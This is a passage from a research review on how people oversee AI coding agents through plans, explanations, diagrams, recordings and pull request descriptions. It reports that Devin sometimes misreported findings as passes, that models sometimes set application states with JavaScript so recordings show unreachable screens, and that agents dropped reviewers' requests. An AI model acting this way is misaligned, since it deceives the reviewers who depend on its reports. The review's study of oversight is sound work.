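Phasewise is the closest to a coding agent's plan mode. An editable assumption might be that a column contains only numbers, and a plan could rely on that assumption when it is false.

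Participants completed two tasks with each system, such as finding Nivea's five highest-rated products. The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that every task contained two problems that the model would get wrong without help. In the Nivea task, for example, the model overlooked the company's sub-brands and didn't clean the ratings column. Participants knew they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes.

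Participants felt significantly more in control with the two editable systems than with the conversational one. They also found it easier to check the solution and to intervene when the AI went wrong. One said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

The results for finding errors were less encouraging. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when at least one problem remained, and the researcher had to give a hint. They needed 13 hints with the conversational system, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. These differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.606), nor were the differences in the time people took. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that participants' feeling of control was self-reported and that later work should measure actual control.

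Eighteen participants are too few to rule out a real benefit. A fall from 13 hints to 8 would matter if a larger study replicated it. But the higher ratings for ease of checking are not evidence that people checked better.

The participants could write code and had a clear reason to look for errors, so they resembled developers far more than the people in He and colleagues' experiment did. But in all three systems they could also find mistakes by reading the code and inspecting the results, so the experiment can't show how many they would have found from the plan alone. Some preferred not to judge the plan by itself. One said that even when it looked reasonable, "part of me wants to just see what it does".

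Phasewise also left people feeling significantly more overwhelmed by information than the conversational system did. Its data summaries helped at least one participant, who looked at the data next to an assumption, noticed that some television dramas had "Unknown" as their genre, and corrected the assumption. Reviewers can't make that comparison when a plan contains only the agent's description of the code.

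### Why a plausible text persuades

An implementation plan usually gives reasons as well as steps, so research on AI explanations may help account for these results. In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept whatever the AI recommended, instead of helping them, as hoped, to notice bad reasoning and reject the answer.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. Some people also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review or a short argument. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so copying the AI was not the best strategy.

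People who received the AI's recommendation and confidence level did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation gave no significant improvement. With the beer reviews, for example, average accuracy was 89 percent without explanations and 88 percent with them. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly canceled out.

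Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's errors on these reviews and learned to rely on it less. Developers who know the code well may also be able to spot an agent's errors, but those working in unfamiliar code are probably more likely to be swayed by its account.

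The researchers also tried showing evidence for a second answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer, so listing alternatives in a coding plan may also have limited benefit, at least for a reader who can't tell which alternative is better.

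*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the longer, more fluent explanations that language models write. The 308 participants received difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an AI that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | People who agreed when the AI was right | People who agreed when the AI was wrong |
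|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When there were no sources, people also rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. They knew little that they could check the explanations against, and the wrong explanations were just as well written.

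Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. However, only 119 of the 308 participants clicked on any. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which a model's citations may not be. A coding plan could link each claim about the code to the file that supports it, but a developer would still have to open the file to check it.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 percent of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3 percent). In one contradictory explanation, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave population figures that came to about half. Only three explanations contained such a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so other differences between the questions could have contributed.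 If the pattern holds for plans, a model that writes more consistently could make its remaining errors harder to notice.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations don't always increase overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the whole task, many people will accept the AI's answer. They will probably check more often if the explanation makes it much easier to do so.

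The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI that was right 80 percent of the time suggested an answer. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so a person could find the mistake by following the route instead of solving the maze.

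In the first study, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected an effect on medium ones. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, as a colored line is compared with written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more.

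These results fit with those of Bansal and colleagues, because checking a short argument about a logic question may take as much thought as answering the question. They also suggest that a coding plan could make its reader more careful when its claims are easy to check. Suppose the agent writes in its plan for the insurance company's claims panel that the central claims system updates immediately. A reader who doubts this may have to search the codebase or ask a colleague. If the plan includes the schedule setting the agent based this on, the reader may see within seconds that the system updates overnight.

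Maze answers were unusually easy to check, though, because the whole maze was on the screen and a line through a wall proved an answer wrong. A coding plan shows only the parts of the codebase that the agent treated as relevant. Evidence beside each statement can make a false premise easier to catch, but it won't help a reader notice that the agent didn't account for withdrawn claims.

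## Does a plan designed for review lead to better software?

A coding plan can contain the steps, files and tests that Abubakar and colleagues consider the minimum without revealing that the agent guessed how the central claims system works. Felder and colleagues designed a plan format that makes such guesses visible and built Waypoint around it. They compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, and followed every plan through to finished code.

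### A plan that labels its guesses

A Waypoint plan is a text file that stays with the project. It begins with the expected result, what the change will leave out, and a note of which code, documents and outside systems the agent inspected and which it couldn't reach. The agent then lists the most important assumptions and labels each one with its support:

- evidence in the code, with the file and the place in it
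- a claim from a named outside source
- a planned check that will test the assumption
- nothing, in which case it is only an assertion

If an assumption has no evidence in the code, the agent must either link it to a check or explain what would happen if it were false. If the plan labeled as "unsupported" the assumption that the central claims system updates immediately, even a newcomer would have a reason to ask about it. But the agent can only label guesses it recognizes. Waypoint tells it to reread the draft for assumptions it used without stating, and nobody else confirms that it found them all.

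Where the agent makes a new or unconventional choice, the plan gives the reason and the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase of the work ends with pass-or-fail checks. If the agent can run a check itself, the plan lists the command and the expected result. Other checks, such as whether a page looks right, stay open until a person decides. Code-level detail is in expandable sections.

Developers can comment on a passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, or add and remove checks. Anything they don't reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because requiring a series of confirmations could itself lead to rubber-stamping. The drawback is that an assumption nobody read looks the same as one somebody checked.

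The agent revises the plan after each round of comments. Once the developer approves it, Waypoint also instructs the agent to run every check and record the evidence, so any difference in the finished code could come from these instructions rather than the review.

### Sixteen developers and two features

The 16 participants were five junior developers, two mid-level developers, two senior developers, a tech lead, four students and two researchers. Only two had more than five years of experience, but all used AI coding assistants at least weekly. Each person planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. They used Waypoint for one feature and the agent's own plan mode for the other, and the order of the tools and features varied between participants. Half worked with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, and half with Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol.

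Felder and colleagues took both tickets from Karakeep's unresolved issues, so that the agents would be less likely to have seen a finished solution in training. One ticket asked for a trash folder from which users could restore bookmarks or delete them permanently, and the other asked for a way to arrange and pin bookmarks within a list. The researchers also chose features with clear requirements, and each ticket listed what to build, what to leave out and how to recognize success.

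Participants revised each plan until they believed an agent could carry it out reliably on its own. They then accepted it and never saw the code. Agents implemented all 32 accepted plans without further human help, and the researchers added 16 runs in which the agent had no plan.

### What reviewers did with the extra time

Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with ordinary plan mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Fourteen of the 16 participants took longer with Waypoint. Participants sent plans back for revision 21 times in each condition, but asked for more with Waypoint. Felder and colleagues split every message into separate requests, questions and approvals, and sorted these by purpose.

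| Purpose | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Correct or add to the software's behavior | 7 | 15 |
| Choose how to build something | 7 | 6 |
| Ask for clarification | 11 | 17 |
| Ask for more detail | 3 | 8 |
| Change how the plan is presented | 12 | 7 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Approve a passage | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

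The change in the purpose of people's requests is more interesting than the change in their number, since approvals account for eight of the requests that make up the difference. With ordinary plan mode, people used many of their requests to make the plan readable or manage the agent, whereas with Waypoint they asked more about what the software should do and how to tell whether it worked.

Much of this gain came with the extra time. Participants made a request about behavior or verification about once every ten minutes with ordinary plan mode and once every eight minutes with Waypoint. Waypoint's format may have encouraged them to keep reading, which would be a benefit, but it didn't make them much faster at finding things to change.

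A request doesn't necessarily mean that the reader found an error. The participant who asked for a 30-day limit on the trash folder was adding a detail to a feature that the ticket had made optional. Felder and colleagues didn't plant any mistakes in the plans, so they couldn't calculate what share of mistakes the reviewers caught. Even in a study about reviewing plans, seven of the 32 sessions had no requests. The researchers don't report how many of those sessions used Waypoint.

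### Every version passed the tests

The researchers tested whether each finished version did what the ticket required, using 15 tests for the trash folder and 13 for the list ordering. All 32 versions built from approved plans passed every test, as did all 16 built without a plan.

This is a ceiling effect, meaning the tests were too easy for these agents to show a difference between the conditions. The tickets were clear, which left the agent little room to misunderstand the request, and both models could build what the tickets described. Neither approval nor planning had any failures to prevent on these tests, though a harder or vaguer ticket might have produced some.

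The result still suggests that a capable agent, given a clear ticket for a feature of this size, will probably get the main behavior right without plan review. But there were only 16 runs, and even with no failures among them, the true failure rate without a plan could be as high as about 17 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The tests also checked only the database and the server code behind the features, not the screens that users would see or the background programs that update the search index.

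Waypoint's extra review therefore took nearly ten minutes per plan without producing any improvement that these tests could detect. By the earlier break-even estimate, the review makes up for that time only if it prevents about one more hour-long error in every six plans.

### What the tests missed

One participant's ordinary plan included changes to the server, the website and the mobile app, but the agent stopped after the server work. Its code passed all the ticket tests, which did not cover the website or the app. It failed type checking, an automatic check that the parts of a program pass one another the right kinds of data. The plan was not at fault, so reading it more closely would not have helped, but somebody comparing the finished work with it would have quickly noticed the missing parts.

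Felder and colleagues reported several other measures of the finished code:

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that passed type checking | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Versions that broke none of the project's existing tests | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average number of tests the agent added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Reviewers' requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
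| Average time to implement | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost to implement | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Waypoint did better on every measure of quality, although the differences in the first two rows are only two versions each and could easily be due to chance. The fourth row shows the most striking difference. The researchers took the 51 requests that had made it into an accepted plan and concerned behavior, implementation or verification, and checked the code, test results and log of the agent's actions for each one. Agents carried out 94 percent of these requests with Waypoint and 61 percent with ordinary plan mode.

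The individual failures don't support the conclusion that agents ignore corrections unless a plan has Waypoint's format. Agents dropped seven requests after ordinary planning, none of which corrected what the software should do. Six concerned tests, a final check or delivering the work in stages. The seventh asked for a cleaner way to organize access to the data, which the agent began and then mostly bypassed. One of Waypoint's two failures was arguably worse for users, because the agent built the server's part of a restore feature but left out the requested interface.

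The gap is therefore mostly in verification, and Waypoint instructed the agent to run the plan's checks and record the results. An ordinary plan with the same instruction might have done as well. The 51 requests were also spread unevenly across 13 participants, and one careless run could account for several failures. Felder and colleagues sensibly report these counts without a significance test.

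In the Waypoint runs, agents also kept a record of each check. They marked 161 checks as complete and attached evidence to each, such as the output of a command. Another 49 checks needed a person's judgment and stayed open. These records could help a reviewer find work that the agent left out, but no participant saw them. Because the agent wrote the records about its own work, a reviewer would still need to check at least some of them independently.

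### More confidence, but no clear gain in understanding

On five-point scales, participants rated themselves more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 versus 3.38). They also reported more trust in the tool (3.81 versus 3.25) and more control over the plan (4.13 versus 3.25). Fourteen of the 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes.

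Participants' understanding did not clearly improve. After each session, they answered three questions from memory, two about the codebase and one about how the plan handled a particular requirement. Their scores did not differ significantly between the two tools, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. However, when asked to compare the tools directly, 15 of 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding.

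The extra confidence may have been justified. A reviewer can reasonably approve a plan without remembering how the code works, as long as the plan states its assumptions and evidence. Felder and colleagues call this "justified delegation", in which a person authorizes a particular plan because of its terms and evidence, without relying on general trust in the agent. Participants rated themselves better able to judge the assumptions in Waypoint plans (3.81 versus 3.13). A three-question quiz about an unfamiliar codebase would be a poor measure of that ability, and with 16 people it could easily miss a modest gain in understanding.

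A study of a different task provides some evidence for this reading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. One summary listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions behind the agent's answer, while another showed the agent's steps as a flowchart. People recognized wrong answers 65 percent of the time with the list and 39 percent with the flowchart. With the flowchart and the other formats, they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a plan made up of sensible steps carries the same risk.

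This is only weak evidence for putting assumptions where readers can see them. Each format came with its own three questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand, whereas an agent can't list assumptions that it has made but not identified.

Waypoint may instead have made people feel safer without making them better judges. Labels, checklists and rejected alternatives make a plan look thorough even when its contents are wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, people trusted sound and flawed plans equally often, and in several experiments on AI explanations, people accepted more wrong answers when those answers came with an explanation.

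In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the checks provided. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

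That study shows that a developer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is sound, but its participants reviewed finished code, not plans, so it doesn't show that Waypoint's users were overconfident. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though each group had only six or seven people. Felder and colleagues' mostly junior participants may therefore have benefited less from Waypoint's assumptions than experienced developers would.

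The Waypoint study doesn't show which of the two readings is correct. Nearly all the plans led to working software, so developers' greater willingness to proceed was mostly justified, but a format that merely reassured them would have produced the same result. To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to give developers some plans with false assumptions and see whether Waypoint made them less willing to approve those plans in particular.

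Such an experiment should also test the parts of Waypoint separately. The two conditions differed in how the agent wrote the plan, how the tool displayed it, how people gave feedback and how the agent carried out the plan, and any of these could explain a difference in results. For example, adding Waypoint's comment feature to an ordinary plan might produce most of the feeling of control. The results also come from two features in one web application that the participants had only just seen.

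### Approving tests instead of steps

Another way to check an agent's understanding is to show the person an example of what the software would do. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and university collaborators, does this with tests. A person describes a short function, and a language model writes several candidate versions and some possible tests. The system runs every test on every candidate and shows the person a test that some candidates pass and others fail. It then discards the candidates that don't fit the person's answer.

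For example, a user might request a function that accepts lowercase words joined with an underscore. The system asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". A user who wants exactly two words answers no, and the system discards every candidate function that accepts three.

To choose which test to show, TiCoder gives each one a score. If *p* candidates pass the test and *f* candidates fail it:

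score = min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

A test that splits ten candidates five and five scores 1, so either answer eliminates half of them. A test that nine pass and one fails scores 1/9. If all ten behave the same way, the test scores 0 and can't help choose between them. The method therefore misses errors that all the candidates share. If every version of the claims panel omits withdrawn claims in the same way, no test will reveal a disagreement about them.

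The first paper on the system, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used only simulated users. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues then tested it with 15 people in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Participants had to find the one correct version among five supplied by GPT-3.5 and the researchers, or decide that none was correct. Each person did one task without tests, one judging whether a proposed test was right, and one supplying the expected output themselves.

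| Method | Correct choices | Average time | Reported mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45.5 |
| Judge two proposed tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28.0 |
| Supply the output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 29.5 |

The improvement was statistically significant for judging tests but not for supplying outputs. Neither method significantly changed the time people took. Unlike the Waypoint study, this experiment used code with known errors and measured whether people avoided them, so it is much better evidence on whether people catch errors. Part of the improvement is mechanical, because a correct answer leaves only three or four candidates to choose from, though removing wrong options is the purpose of the method.

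It also showed how a wrong approval can do harm. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer in a proposed test accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. TiCoder would then have discarded every correct version of the code, leaving none for even a careful reviewer to find.

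These results are now mainly of historical interest. The functions were a few lines long, GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and the participants could not edit the code or the request. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a later account of the study, describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 were academics. On larger sets of problems, Fakhoury and colleagues again used a simulated user who always gave the right answer. One answer raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of 427 short problems from 67 to 82 percent, and four more raised it only to 84 percent. Real users would do worse, as the people who wrote 3 showed.

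The idea could still be useful in plan review. Waypoint's checks already state what a finished feature must do, but many are commands that mean little to a manager. A question such as "If a customer withdraws a claim, should it disappear from the panel?" is easier to answer, and the agent could turn the answer into a test that its code must pass. None of these studies tested this with a coding plan for a whole feature.

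### Changing the plan during the work

A single approval before work starts can't catch problems that appear only during the work, as many did when Shafique and colleagues' agents rewrote the Linux programs. One response is to let people change the plan as results come in.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024; later published at CHI 2026) describes a system that works this way for academic research. The agent writes a plan inside the researcher's document, and each step belongs to either the agent or the researcher. The researcher can run one step, correct its results, and change the remaining steps before continuing. For example, the researcher could add papers that the agent's search missed before the agent summarizes the papers, or rerun the search with different venues.

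Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields each tried Cocoa and a chat window with the same GPT-4o agent, on questions about the research literature from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3 for chat), and nobody rated it lower than chat. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans and spent 34 percent of the session passively reading the agent's output, compared with 54 percent with chat.

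Feng and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people found, and an edited step was not necessarily wrong. For instance, one participant changed later steps after a search turned up useful terms they hadn't expected. The study is evidence that people will revise a plan during the work if the tool makes it easy, and that they like doing so. It compared Cocoa with chat, not with an editable plan that people approve once, so its results can't show how much the later revisions helped.

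Coding would be a harder test of step-by-step review, because a half-finished software change may not run, while a researcher can often judge a list of papers at a glance. Stopping after every step would also cause the frequent interruptions that plan approval is supposed to avoid. Even so, people seem to want some stops. In a 48-person experiment reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 81 percent of participants preferred checkpoints during the work to a single confirmation at the end.

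### Asking more often when the risk is higher

A fixed rule about when an agent should ask for approval will waste time on simple changes or miss dangerous ones. Participants in the Waypoint study already adjusted their planning to the size of the task. One would skip planning for small features but use Waypoint for a large one that touched many files, and another preferred ordinary plan mode for small bug fixes. Wu and colleagues suggest building agents that adjust to risk, so that low-risk actions proceed automatically, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. They leave it to future studies to test whether this would improve people's decisions.

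Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent that tries to learn the rule from the developer. Their survey of 21 software engineers found that 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review, but 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones. Hedwig first applies any absolute rules, such as never editing the settings of the live system. It then estimates how acceptable a proposed action is from 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the published demonstration, the thresholds were:

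- above 0.90, the action proceeds without notice
- from 0.20 to 0.90, it proceeds but Hedwig flags it for later inspection
- below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks

The researchers tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, and no human users. They trained it on 20 made-up decisions from each developer, gave it two small tasks with 11 file changes in total, and ran each setup once. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes each developer would have wanted to see.

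For the cautious developer, the judge marked four changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four, even though the file included an explicit instruction to ask about the kind of change it missed. For the permissive developer, the judge marked no changes. Claude Code asked about none, but Hedwig asked four times.

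Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few changes and only one run of each setup, these figures are closer to an illustration than a test. The figures also measure only whether the agent asks at the right moment, and not whether the person then notices a problem. Fewer and better-chosen questions might make people read more carefully, but nobody has measured that for Hedwig.

Learning from approvals also carries a risk. After five approvals of changes to one file, Hedwig is less likely to ask about that file again. This saves time if the developer read the changes carefully, but if they approved without reading, Hedwig may count their inattention as trust and ask even less often. Hedwig does record how carefully the developer reviews each change, and developers can withdraw the trust they have given. But time spent on a screen is an imperfect sign of reading, and a developer who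 approves without reading has little reason to withdraw trust until something breaks.

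## Do diagrams, screenshots and recordings help people judge finished work?

Participants in the Waypoint study approved their plans but never saw the code. At work, someone has to decide whether to accept the finished change. Reading a large diff can take hours, so agents also return material that is quicker to take in, such as a diagram of what changed, a recording of the new feature or a written summary. But the agent usually decides what goes into this material, so a reviewer who relies on it is partly trusting the agent's account of its own work.

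### Diagrams of what changed

Reviewers can't easily see from a diff how the parts of a system fit together. A diagram can show the parts as boxes and their connections as arrows. If the agent that built the claims panel also rerouted the company's login service, a reviewer might miss this among hundreds of changed lines but notice a new arrow between two unrelated boxes. However, a diagram leaves out what happens inside each box, so it looks the same whether the code mixes up two customers' temporary data or keeps it separate.

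A diagram that an agent draws while planning shows the structure it intends to build, which may differ from the finished code. A diagram made from the finished code avoids that problem, but it can still misrepresent the code.

Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried out diagrams made after the work. Their tool, Rasoi, maps the codebase after an agent has changed it, compares the map with the previous one, and marks the parts and connections that the agent added, modified or removed. Developers can start with the whole system and zoom in on smaller parts. To keep the map readable, Rasoi shows only the main modules and explicit connections, so it may leave out a small side effect.

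Twelve people, eight of them PhD students, used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service more robust. Rasoi's map showed that something was missing, and the developer found that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked for a web application to be split into modules, but the map showed no new parts even at the most detailed level, so the developer became suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken. In a machine-learning project, the map showed that the agent had not updated the loading and evaluation scripts, which explained why training seemed to run but the results improved little.

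These errors were real, and two were omissions, which are hard to spot in a diff because a module the agent never created doesn't appear there. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the errors the developers would have found from the diff or by running the program. Nobody counted the errors that the maps didn't reveal, either.

Ten of the 12 participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. Sahni and colleagues argue that oversight tools should aim for this result. The aim is sensible, but the confidence is self-reported, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that developers were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one.

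### How an agent films its work

*Defying Gravity*, AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by Antigravity's product engineering lead, Kevin Hou, describes how Antigravity makes a browser recording. The agent controls a Chrome browser, where it can click, scroll and run JavaScript. In Hou's demonstration, the agent added a small pop-up card to a page of random artworks, then returned a recording of itself using the page, with a blue circle marking the mouse. The model can also make further changes based on how the page looks.

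Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, follows a more elaborate procedure. Cognition's *Testing & Video Recordings* sets out the steps:

1. After opening a pull request, Devin offers to test the application. If the user accepts, it starts the software and logs in to any services it needs.
2. It reads the diff and the code, and writes a short test plan for the "single most important end-to-end flow". The user can correct this plan.
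3. It records the screen while it clicks through the steps, and adds labels that mark what it is testing.
4. The system edits the video, cutting down idle time, slowing around the labeled moments and zooming in on clicks.

The labels also help keep Devin's reports accurate. Pesok (2026), a Cognition engineer, writes in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale* that Devin "will lie less about its findings" if it writes down what it expects just before each action. The written prediction makes it harder for Devin to explain away a surprising result as a pass. Cognition gives no figures, but it presumably saw enough false passes to look for a remedy.

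In February 2026, Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* introduced a similar feature. It attaches videos, screenshots and logs to the pull request, so a reviewer can see the result without downloading and running the new code. Warp, another coding tool, also leaves idle time out of its videos, according to its guide *Computer Use*. This makes a long test easier to watch, but the viewer may be unable to tell whether a page took one second to load or twenty.

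The software in a recording can also differ from the software in the pull request. *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* (Nelle and Robbins) describes an agent that added links from a plugin's components to their source code and filmed itself clicking each one. To reach the page, the agent had temporarily bypassed a setting that kept the page hidden. It restored the setting before submitting the code, brought in the latest changes from the main codebase and resolved the resulting conflicts. All of this is normal practice, but resolving conflicts can introduce errors, and the recording was apparently made before that step.

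### What a successful login proves

Suppose an agent builds the login page for an insurance company's website and returns a 30-second recording. In it, the agent types an email address and password, clicks a button, and a list of claims appears. The recording shows that one path worked once, for one account, which rules out some serious failures, such as a missing page or a dead button.

| Question | What the recording shows | Evidence that would answer it |
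|---|---|---|
| Can a customer with the right password log in? | Yes, on this occasion | The recording, or a test of the same steps |
| Does the site refuse a wrong password? | Nothing | A test that submits one and expects a refusal |
| Can one customer open another's claims? | Nothing | A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's claim |
| What happens on a slow network? | Nothing | A test that delays the server's reply |
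| Does the site store passwords safely? | Nothing | Reading the code that stores them |

The agent could also record a login attempt with a wrong password, but it can only record cases it has thought of. All six applications in Datadog's test let any logged-in user open everyone else's documents. A recording of one person logging in, uploading a file and finding it again would not have revealed this flaw in any of them.

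A recording is therefore much stronger evidence when it shows a failure than when it shows a success. If the wrong claims appear, the reviewer can send the work back without reading any code, but most of the checking remains if the right ones appear.

Screenshots and walkthroughs aren't sufficient for validating an agent's work, although Google has promoted Antigravity's as "the necessary and sufficient context" for doing so. Cognition is more careful. It calls its recordings a "quick sanity check" and refers users who need wider coverage to their automated tests. Yet it also describes the ideal recording as one that makes a reviewer think "yep, it works" and merge the pull request.

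Even the path shown in a recording may be misleading. Pesok reports that models sometimes run JavaScript to put the application into the desired state instead of clicking through it. The video could then show a screen that a real user cannot reach. Models can also miss a brief notification because they took the screenshot too early or too late.

### Screenshots in ordinary code review

Programmers attached screenshots to pull requests long before agents did. Hao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions*, collected about 2.5 million pull requests by human authors from 647 GitHub repositories where the practice is established. They sampled 891 pull requests that included images, animations or videos, and matched each with two that had none but came from the same repository and were similar in purpose and size.

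| | With visuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of comments | 5.89 | 4.13 |
| Average number of reviewers | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| Median time from first response to merge | 5.9 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Comments about how the software looks or behaves on screen | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Requests with a later fix to the appearance | 4.7% | 1.2% |

The total time to merge did not differ significantly between requests with and without visuals. Hao and colleagues conclude that visuals are associated with closer scrutiny of what users see, but not with faster review. They are probably right about the association, but the screenshots may not have caused the scrutiny, because the study did not match requests on whether they changed the interface. People mostly attach screenshots when they have changed something visible, and such changes would draw more comments about appearance even without a picture.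 The differences in comments, reviewers and timing were also small compared with the variation between individual requests. Only about 8 percent of the comments on requests with visuals referred to the visual.

Most of the visuals would also have been hard to check. Depending on the format, 81 to 93 percent showed the software after the change, but only 7 to 16 percent showed it before. A picture of a correctly aligned menu doesn't show that the menu was ever misaligned. Hao and colleagues suggest that projects ask for the same view before and after any change to existing behavior. An agent could easily supply both views.

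None of this measures whether reviewers catch more errors. To test that, researchers would need to give people sound and faulty changes, with and without a screenshot or recording, and count how many faulty ones they accept. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes a related one, in which reviewers would see the diff alone, the full log of the agent's run, or selected evidence from that log. Its main measure would be how often they approve incorrect changes.

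### Can an agent read its own screenshots?

An agent that tests its own work has to look at the screen and decide whether what it shows is correct. Models are now very good at this sort of task on average, but many of their remaining mistakes are in vision.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, with and without images. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73 percent to errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Both errors could matter on a web page, where an agent may need to notice that a button has moved or that a list of five claims shows only four.

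Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score for consistently correct answers by only 3 percentage points on vision questions, compared with 42 on mathematical and symbolic questions.

The researchers chose questions that some models had already got wrong, and 58 percent of the questions included an image, so the 73 percent figure doesn't mean that models misread most screenshots. The models also had to answer in one turn without tools, whereas a coding agent can zoom in, take another screenshot or read the page's text directly. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested visual reasoning on other tasks, models working as agents made only about a fifth fewer mistakes such as misidentifying an object.

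The exam results are also a reason to show people screenshots. People were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones, and models showed the opposite order. If this holds for software, a person who glances at the screenshot may catch something the agent overlooked, while the agent's written statement that the page looked correct would only repeat its mistake.

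### When the description and the code disagree

Agents also describe finished work in walkthroughs and pull request descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 pull requests from five agents for descriptions that did not fit the changes. They gave each one a score:

match = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

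*Scope* measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. *Files* measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, so the score drops if the description claims new tests but the agent changed no test file. *Task* measures whether the wording suits the type of work, such as a bug fix.

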